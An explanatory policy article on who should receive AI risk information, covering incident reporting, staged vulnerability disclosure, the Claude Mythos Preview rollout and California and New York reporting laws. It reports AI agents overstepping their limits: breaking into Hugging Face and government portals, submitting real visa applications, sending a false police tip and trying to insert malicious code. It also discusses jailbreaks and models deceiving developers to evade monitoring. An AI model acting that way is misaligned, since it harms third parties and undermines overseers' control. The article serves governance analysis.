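# Who should be told about AI risk: disclosure to regulators, investors, standards bodies and the public

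## What risk information do AI companies hold, and who could be told?

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models, use them in-house and see them fail, often well before a customer or an official sees the same model. Most of what they learn about the risks stays inside the company until someone there discloses it. Each disclosure has an audience (the people or bodies that receive the information) and a channel (the route it takes, such as a confidential report to a regulator, a filing for investors or a post on the company's website).

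At the end of November 2026, AI companies still mostly decided for themselves what risk information to share and with whom. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found no US federal law that clearly requires a developer to report a test breakout by an AI agent (a model that works through long tasks on its own, with tools such as a web browser). The European Union and California have reporting requirements, and New York and Illinois follow in 2027, but Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition of a reportable incident.

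Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that without disclosure, regulators and the public cannot judge whether a company manages its risks adequately. Deciding whom to tell is harder than justifying disclosure, because the possible recipients differ so much in what they can do.

### What developers know

Some of the information concerns what a model could do in the wrong hands. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had decided that the model did reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could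 find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. In one test it chained flaws in a hardened browser until it could run commands on the underlying computer. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, since Astra was not yet on sale.

Companies also hold information about how well their safeguards work, separate from how dangerous a model could be without them. Campos and colleagues base their framework on this distinction. One set of indicators tracks danger, such as a score on hacking tasks, and another tracks protection, such as how often people get round the model's refusals. When a danger score passes a threshold, the framework requires a certain level of protection. Judging how risky a product is takes both kinds of information. OpenAI gave both for Astra. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak"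 tests, which try to talk a model out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters around the model for the requests Astra did not refuse.

Developers also know the size and timing of their training runs. The usual measure of size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept the largest such run it had planned on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August. *Path to Astra* gives the restart date but no figure for the run's size.

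Companies also hold risk information from their own staff's use of unreleased models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company cut off internal access to one such model after unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, and later restored limited access with new safeguards.

Incidents are the most familiar kind of risk information. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications from the model in May and August, and processed none of them. Anthropic itself told the government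 about the episode.

On 16 October 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued voluntary practices for control incidents involving AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition doesn't require harm to an outsider, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. The agencies use "near-miss" for an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. In ordinary safety language, the term is broader and covers any event that could have caused serious harm but did not. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting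 Regimes* lists agents' attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project among recent events. People care about near misses because even a failed attempt of this kind, which hurts nobody, reveals what the agent will try.

A company can disclose only what it has noticed. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, so most of the delay the police complained about came before anyone at the company knew.

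### Who could be told

Government bodies have the widest powers. They can order a company to stop, fine it, warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, and in the worst case evacuate people. Different agencies hold these powers, so a regulator that can fine a developer may have no way to protect a water plant.

Affected third parties usually need this information most urgently. A business that learns an agent has entered its server can close the hole, change its passwords, search its records for other damage and, later, sue. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent behaviour that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimated that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. The count is his own, and his firm sells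 protection to potential victims, but the named cases include Hugging Face, an Australian government portal and the State Department. Some third parties need to be told before anything has happened to them. During testing, Astra found and used two unknown flaws in other people's software, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the maintainers, who can write the patch.

Developers who are told about a fault in another company's model can look for it in their own. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI began to publish accounts of its models' misbehaviour more quickly in September 2026 because rivals might meet the same problems once their systems reached similar capabilities. But a rival may also learn something commercially useful from the disclosure.

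Standards bodies write the technical rules that a careful developer should follow, and independent assessors, such as auditors and evaluators, check developers' claims. Neither can contain an incident under way. According to Hoefer, disclosure gives evaluators real behaviour to test for and shows standards bodies which precautions work. He adds that insurers could learn which controls reduce risk and charge accordingly.

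Investors can reprice a company's shares, refuse it funding, vote against its directors or sue if it misled them. These actions affect the company's incentives but do not directly fix a model.

The last audience is the public, including journalists, researchers and campaigners. They can vote, stop buying a company's products, and press the other audiences to do their jobs, but only if they hear about the problem. So far, they have not heard through mandatory reports. GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, traces public knowledge of the recent incidents to independent research and to disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

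### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "reporting" to mean any flow of safety information out of a company. The most careful attempt to separate these flows is the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

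The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Its purpose is collective learning and prevention, and no single event triggers it. It depends on trust, because participants who expect a penalty or a lost advantage will stop contributing. The Forum's members have shared information this way under a voluntary agreement since 2025.

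Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of an event that meets set criteria. Reports go one way, typically from a company to a government, within a fixed period after the event, and the law usually requires them. Their purpose is to let the authority see what is happening and oversee it.

Incident response means containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering. It happens in real time, mostly inside the affected developer, with outside specialists, affected parties or government agencies joining when needed.

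A developer might discover a new way to bypass its model's refusals. Telling other laboratories so that they can test for it is sharing. If someone has already used the method to cause harm that the law covers, notifying the regulator is reporting, and shutting down the accounts involved is response. One discovery can call for all three at once, which is probably why people confuse them.

The Forum warns against using one mechanism for all three jobs. If taking part in a sharing group could trigger a legal duty to report, companies would share less. If the definition of a reportable incident is too broad, agencies will receive so many minor reports that serious ones are hard to find. Companies will interpret a vague definition differently, which makes their reports impossible to compare. Early reports will also be unreliable if deadlines assume that the company has already found the root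 cause. Finally, a duty to report doesn't ensure that the agency receiving the reports has staff who know how to respond.

These points are sensible, and readers can accept the distinction behind them without trusting the Forum. Its view that near misses generally suit voluntary sharing better than mandatory reporting deserves more suspicion. Under that approach, classifying an event as a near miss would let the company, rather than the state, decide whether to disclose it, and the Forum's members are among the companies a mandatory rule would bind. GovAI instead recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. To address the fear of punishment, it would pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

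The disagreement depends largely on whether companies would volunteer such events if left alone, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Google's silence about Gemini supports GovAI's side, but OpenAI published six incidents in September that no outsider seems to have forced it to disclose. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI also set itself deadlines of six business days for a case that is ready to publish and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, particularly those that involve third parties, can take longer. This schedule is a reasonable answer to the Forum's worry about premature reports, but it allows the longest delays in the cases where outsiders have most at stake.

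### Which documents reach which readers

The Forum's scheme does not include investors or the general public, who mostly depend on published documents. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, compared these documents by readership in its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (July 2026). The draft rates each type as "primary", "relevant" or "limited" for six audiences. "Primary" means the audience uses the document widely and companies often write it for them.

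SEC filings are documents that companies selling shares to the US public submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards, so it may appear long after staff have started using the model internally. OpenAI promised to give a fuller account of Astra's safety tests in the system card at launch.

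| Document | Primary audiences | Rating for investors |
|---|---|---|
| SEC filings or equivalent | Investors, regulators, insurers | Primary |
| European sustainability statements | Investors, civil society and labour, regulators | Primary |
| Model and system cards | Regulators, business clients and developers, insurers, safety researchers | Relevant |
| Voluntary sustainability reports | Civil society and labour | Relevant |
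| Voluntary AI reports | Civil society and labour | Relevant |
| Transparency reports (user data, content rules) | Civil society and labour, safety researchers | Limited |
| Public reports under specific regulations | Regulators | Limited |
| Incident reports | Regulators, business clients and developers, insurers, safety researchers | Limited |

Regulators are a primary audience for five of the eight types of risk information, and investors for two. Investors get the lowest rating as an audience for incident reports, as do civil society and labour. Insurers use both financial filings and incident reports, so a bad safety record could affect a company's finances through its premiums even if no shareholder read an incident report.

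The table is a general analysis from a draft. Its ratings are not based on survey figures, and it describes who uses these documents, not who should. Incident information can also reach investors in summary. Partnership on AI suggests AI incident reports as one metric a company might include in its corporate reporting, and reporting standards require companies to disclose whatever is material, roughly anything that could sway an investor's decision. The table has no column for affected third parties. If someone else's AI agent breaks into a hospital's server, the hospital may be neither a client nor an investor, and none of these documents is written with it in mind.

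### Five tests for a recipient

Sending information to someone achieves little unless they can use it. Five questions help to tell the useful recipients from the others:

1. Can the recipient understand the information?
2. Can the recipient act on it?
3. Can the recipient keep it safe?
4. Can the recipient check it?
5. Can anyone hold the recipient to account for doing nothing?

Understanding risk information takes expertise. An engineer at a rival laboratory who sees a 91.5% refusal rate will know to ask which requests were tested and how hard the testers tried, while most shareholders will see a high number and feel reassured.

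An institution's ability to act on a disclosure depends on its formal powers and on which office or person receives the disclosure. Fischer and Presta recount that when OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. The Australian government had ample power to respond, but whoever was reading that inbox probably did not.

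Safekeeping matters because some true information is dangerous in itself (an information hazard). A software maintainer who learns of an unknown flaw can fix it quietly, but if the same description is published a week before the patch, attackers can use it. Companies also have a legal reason to care about confidentiality. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report, which records what engineers knew and when, is as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure.

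Checking a company's claims usually requires access to something besides its own account. OpenAI itself ran the jailbreak tests on Astra, and readers of the result cannot repeat them, but an assessor with access to the model could. The October practices call for developers to keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did in an incident.

It is easy to overlook whether those who receive a warning are accountable for failing to act on it, because attention tends to stay on the company that made the disclosure. A regulator that does not act on a warning may later have to explain why to a legislature or a court, but a rival developer that does not act on the same warning usually will not have to explain itself to anyone.

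## Which recipient should get which information, and in what order?

Most researchers who have worked on AI disclosure would give different information to different recipients, and some also set an order, to balance outside scrutiny against the need to protect sensitive information. When a company discloses a danger widely, outsiders can catch false claims and complain if nobody acts, but attackers and competitors can read the disclosure too. Telling one agency in confidence protects dangerous details and trade secrets, but officials can then ignore the warning without being held to account. The agency may also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees, because it depends on them for facts it can't get elsewhere and outsiders can't see how it treats them.

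How hard the conflict is depends on how much detail is disclosed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper, distinguished several kinds. A data hazard is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard is a general idea from which a capable person can work out the rest, and an attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something they could already have found. Working attack code is a data hazard, while the news that a model can write such code is at most an idea or attention hazard. So a company can often disclose that a model has a dangerous capability without publishing the details someone would need to cause harm.

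### Sorting information by recipient

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts what developers know into three categories. "Development and deployment" covers how a company builds its models and what people use them for, including the compute, data and methods of current and upcoming training runs. Only governments would receive this information. "Risks and harms" covers safety tests, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. "Mitigations" covers safeguards, security standards and staff screening, including the times they failed. Governments, other developers and independent experts from universities and civil society would receive both of these categories. The experts would also advise officials on what to ask for.

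The categories are divided more by commercial value than by danger, so a rival developer could not see how much compute a training run uses but could see test results on whether a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. Kolt and colleagues reduce this risk somewhat by asking for experts with very good information security and by proposing that a developer could tell only some agencies about its most dangerous findings. But the only condition they set for including rival developers is reciprocity.

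Under the reciprocity rule, only developers that contribute information receive any. The rule rewards participation and stops free-riding, if the members know things worth learning. But a developer outside the scheme may never be warned of a fault that its model shares with a member's, and its users would be harmed as a result. An exception for urgent warnings would fix most of this problem and only slightly weaken the incentive to contribute.

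Developers also hesitate to go first, because a company that admits a problem when others don't takes the damage to its reputation alone. Kolt and colleagues suggest a deposit that each developer pays on joining and gets back in stages if it takes part in good faith. Rivals and experts could receive reports without the company's name, while governments would see who sent them.

To be a suitable recipient, a government body needs information security, technical competence, governance capacity (the staff, money and legal authority to respond) and independence (reasons to respond impartially).

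Of the qualities a recipient needs, independence is the easiest to forget. An agency could understand a warning, keep it secure and have full power to act on it, yet do nothing because it wants the dangerous model for itself. Kolt and colleagues accept that governments still have to build this combination of qualities. They would rather send cyber findings to a cyber agency and biological findings to a biosecurity agency than send everything to one office.

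They leave open when developers should report. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, starts from a promise that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They would be open with the public unless openness increased risk or revealed commercial secrets out of proportion to its benefit, and would share the rest with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield lists eight things a company could disclose before a large run:

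1. the start and end dates;
2. the expected compute;
3. a description of the training data;
4. the expected capabilities and whether they approach a risk threshold;
5. the plan for monitoring the model during training;
6. the location, owner and power source of the computers;
7. the security measures;
8. who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

A reader can check the first four items on the list against one another, because researchers know roughly how a model's abilities grow with compute and data. If a company plans a very long training run on a huge dataset but predicts a modest model, it should explain why.

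Belfield is clearest about testers and security. He sees little reason to hide the testers' names, since companies publish them afterwards anyway. On security, he would tell the public only whether the measures are good enough to meet the company's promises, and give the details to the home government. For dates, compute, data and expected capabilities, he sets out the potential losses to companies and gains to society but doesn't weigh them. This leaves a large gap, because companies most want to keep these items private. He also notes that giving secrets to the public or a government should raise no competition-law problem, but passing them privately among selected rivals might, so any scheme that includes rival developers has to address that risk.

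A company's own staff usually get a new model first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a report for this period. Several laws now touch on such reports but specify little about their content. In the report, the developer would argue that staff can use the model safely, with evidence on two threats: the AI misbehaving on its own, and an employee or contractor misusing or stealing it. The report covers means, motive and opportunity for each threat. The developer would report every three months, or within 14 days if a jump in capability or a serious incident undermines the old argument.

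The evidence on AI misbehaviour is suitable for a public summary. The evidence on insiders would go only to regulators, in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use details of staff vetting, access rules and monitoring to get around them. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI model could also use a published account of how its developer catches such models to avoid detection. They want companies to consider this when deciding what to redact.

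*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar split, with a general report for the public and details for regulators and trusted evaluators. It also suggests that a company could tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else a little later. Some figures might never be suitable for publication. For example, if a developer announced that it had moved much of its computing power to automated AI research, its rivals might hurry to do the same.

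Charnock and colleagues give a good example of what a small, expert audience can do. David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues concede that a written report is hard to verify without such access, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because the record could later embarrass them. This seems too hopeful, because a record deters lying only if someone can compare it with what happened, and few people could do that with a confidential report.

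The proposals agree on the principle of different versions for different readers. They disagree about where some of the most sensitive items should go:

| Information | Wider option | Narrower option |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for a training run | Belfield: governments and possibly the public | Kolt and colleagues: governments only |
| Staff vetting and access controls | Kolt and colleagues: governments, participating rivals and experts | Delaney and colleagues: regulators only |
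| Evidence of dangerous capabilities | Charnock and colleagues: a public summary, with details for regulators and evaluators | Kolt and colleagues: governments, participating rivals and experts |

Narrower disclosure looks better for staff vetting. Rivals could copy good practice from a general description, and each extra company that holds the details gives spies another place to find them.

### How software security stages disclosure

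Security researchers have decades of practice in deciding who learns of a danger first. Under staged disclosure, which they usually call coordinated disclosure, those who can fix a flaw hear before everyone else:

1. A finder, often an outside researcher, discovers a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project responsible for the software.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw, works out which products have it and starts on a fix.
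3. If the vendor doesn't answer, or many vendors' products share the flaw, the finder can bring in a coordinator. One of the oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It contacts the vendors and tries to get them to release their fixes together, since one vendor's fix can reveal the flaw in another's product.
4. The vendors release a patch and users install it.
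5. The finder or the coordinator publishes the details, so that defenders can check their systems and other researchers can learn from the mistake.

Without a deadline, a vendor could stay at the second step forever. CERT/CC's policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, though it can move the date in unusual cases. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor issues a patch in time, the team waits another 30 days so users can install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes, though it may allow up to 14 more days when a patch is nearly ready. The limit drops to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mostly protects the attackers.

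In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it also publicly announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product the report concerns and when the vendor's deadline expires. It gives no technical details, so attackers learn little they can use. AI developers could copy this practice almost unchanged for faults in their safeguards.

### When the recipient is a state

Staged disclosure depends on the early recipients wanting the flaw fixed. A government may want to exploit it instead, since intelligence agencies use unknown flaws to break into computers. An agency that receives a report of an unpatched flaw could use that flaw in the same way.

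China's rules on software vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, show how telling a government before a patch exists can go wrong. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, usually long before it could have a patch. The rules also restrict publication before a fix and bar anyone who finds a flaw from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the severe Log4j flaw to the software's American maintainers, but the company did not promptly tell the ministry, which then suspended a partnership with it. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how vulnerability reports pass from the ministry's database to bodies that include part of China's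 main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, probably because of the rules. The route the reports take is well documented, but the increase in attacks could have other causes.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security experts objected that many agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal.

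The European duty is still much safer than the Chinese one. It applies only to flaws that someone is already exploiting, so the state rarely learns of a flaw that nobody else knows how to exploit. National teams can also delay sharing a report with other member states when sharing it would be dangerous. By contrast, a company that knows of a dangerous AI capability may be the only one that has it, and a state that receives the details may reasonably see an opportunity to use the capability itself.

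### A capability often has no patch

The software comparison works well for some AI problems. A developer that learns of a new way to get past its model's refusals can retrain the model or add a filter, then publish. The comparison works badly when the problem is a dangerous capability. If a model can help design a pathogen, a software patch can't protect people from infection, and vaccines and screening of DNA orders take far longer than 90 days to put in place. The developer can restrict its own model, but not other companies' models.

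How much time a developer gains by keeping a capability secret therefore depends on how fast others catch up. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, estimated in April 2026 that rivals would match the hacking ability of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). It would be sensible to base the date for publishing the details on how far the ability has spread, since there is no fix to wait for.

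The comparison with software has another weakness, even where a patch exists. In software, the person who finds a flaw usually doesn't work for the vendor and can publish if the vendor stalls. A frontier developer typically discovers its own model's dangerous ability, so no outsider holds the report, and the company faces only the deadlines that the law or its own policy sets.

### Who learned of Claude Mythos Preview, and when

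Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview involved both kinds of disclosure. The model could find unknown flaws in other people's software, which the owners could patch, but nobody could patch its general ability to find and exploit flaws. In one test it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model.

Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. A small outside group, which Anthropic did not name, tried it before the launch. If Delaney and colleagues' 14-day rule had been in force, a regulator would have received a report by about 10 March.

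The public learned about Anthropic's model too soon. *Fortune* revealed it in March, after Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement open to anyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The draft described hacking abilities far ahead of any other model's, and shares in several security companies fell by 5% to 11%. Anthropic also privately warned senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Neither Nolan nor Axios dates the first of these warnings, so it is unclear whether officials heard before *Fortune*'s readers did.

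On 7 April, Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave the model to ten large companies and the Linux Foundation to find and fix flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Everyone else got an announcement and a system card. Anthropic told maintainers about the flaws it had found, and described some of those they had already patched. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match. A company can therefore prove later what it knew without giving attackers the details in the meantime.

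For the software flaws, this was fairly orthodox staged disclosure, and the security technologist Schneier (2026) likened it to responsible disclosure in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*. But the scale was new. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Disclosure deadlines of 45 or 90 days were set when people found flaws one by one, and a volunteer maintainer with hundreds of reports may not be able to meet them.

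Government agencies got access in a stranger order. Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American banks and power plants, but would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon. Two weeks after the launch, CISA still could not use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and defends American ones, was already using it, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly testing it.

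Neither CISA nor the NSA had all four qualities that Kolt and colleagues look for. CISA had the defensive mission but had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told Congress that resources were tighter than he would like. The NSA had the skill and secrecy, but also an obvious interest in using the model for attack, though nobody has shown that it did. CISA later got the model, if *CISA turns to Anthropic's Mythos AI to hunt flaws in federal code*, a post on the blog of the security vendor Paubox, is right.

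Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model early, but most other governments had to wait. *European regulators sidelined on Anthropic superhacking model* (Haeck and Clark, Politico, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left European regulators out. Politico asked eight national cyber agencies, and only Germany's had begun talks with Anthropic but had not been able to test the model, according to a summary in Shopifreaks' *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026). The European Commission sought access for weeks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed around the end of May to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

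### Should a private company choose?

The case for Anthropic's approach is that a general release would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders. The programmer Willison (2026) made this argument on launch day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, saying that the software industry needed time to prepare. Few critics disputed that. They objected to how Anthropic chose who would get access, and to Anthropic being the one to choose.

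In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) thought the company was trying to act responsibly but was still making unilateral decisions about critical infrastructure. He argued that fifty companies could not replace the knowledge of the whole research community, and he wanted specialists in areas such as medical devices and industrial control systems to have access. This is a strong practical objection, since a hospital's equipment may run software that none of the launch partners wrote.

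Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* criticises Anthropic for including no AI accountability organisation among the experts it gathered. Leaving these groups out of the patching work is easy to defend, because they maintain very little software. But they could have asked whether the partners were fixing the flaws they found and why some sectors were missing, questions the chosen companies had little reason to raise.

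Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* goes further, arguing that restricted access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and that governments should put the effort into stronger systems and faster patching. Stronger systems would help no matter who has the model, but they take years to build, and Graham estimated that the defenders had at most 18 months. The sensible course is to restrict access temporarily while building stronger systems and patching faster.

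The obvious alternative, letting the government choose, was soon tested. In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies to the programme, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power. On 12 June, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that date, the Commerce Secretary put the successor models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls covering every location abroad and every foreign national in the United States. An official said that the department acted after another company claimed to have broken through Mythos's safeguards.

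That claim was a disclosure about a safeguard failure, and it went straight to an authority with the power to act. The result also shows why developers might hesitate to share such findings with one another, since a rival could use them to get a model banned. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations, according to Techzine. ENISA began testing it only in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor the British institute had received.

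So government control replaced a company's judgement with a government's, and foreign defenders were no better off. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be ideal for running this work in the medium term. In October it instead expanded its own programme, in which security teams apply to Anthropic for one of three tiers of access.

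## What must AI developers report to governments?

Anthropic briefed some federal agencies about Mythos Preview but not others, and no federal law required it to brief any. The legal duties to report AI risks come from the European Union and three American states. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect the same year as New York's. The EU has required reports of serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission, its executive arm, gained the power to enforce that duty a year later. These laws define an incident so differently that an event developers must report urgently in the EU may not be reportable at all in California.

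### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

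A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them, including how it protects the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.) It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Companies may redact trade secrets or anything that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

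Large developers also report confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Every three months, they send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. A developer can choose a different "reasonable schedule" by writing to the office, and the office cannot refuse. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of a few things in that incident, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

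All frontier developers, large or not, have to report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The act recognises four kinds:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
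4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone suffering harm, which also weakens the act's most urgent deadline. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Because the rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, it can give warning before anyone is harmed only when a model has deceived its developer.

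An incident report needs only the date, a plain description, the reasons why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers file it through a secure portal that members of the public can also use. Cal OES must review developers' reports but need not review those from the public. It can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Nobody can obtain the reports through a public-records request. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also give the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

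The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. For a company that only just counts as large, each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

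Legislators made the bill less strict to answer its opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. They also removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures and narrowed some kinds of incident to include only those that actually cause harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

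The narrower definition soon mattered. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it left out OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The amended text, from the New York State Senate, copies most of California's definitions, including the compute and revenue thresholds and the four kinds of critical safety incident. It also includes California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The two laws differ mostly in who receives the reports and how much power that office has.

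Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger means a company can't postpone the deadline by keeping its investigation open. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when a suspicion became a discovery.

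A developer needs the New York office's agreement before departing from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. The attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

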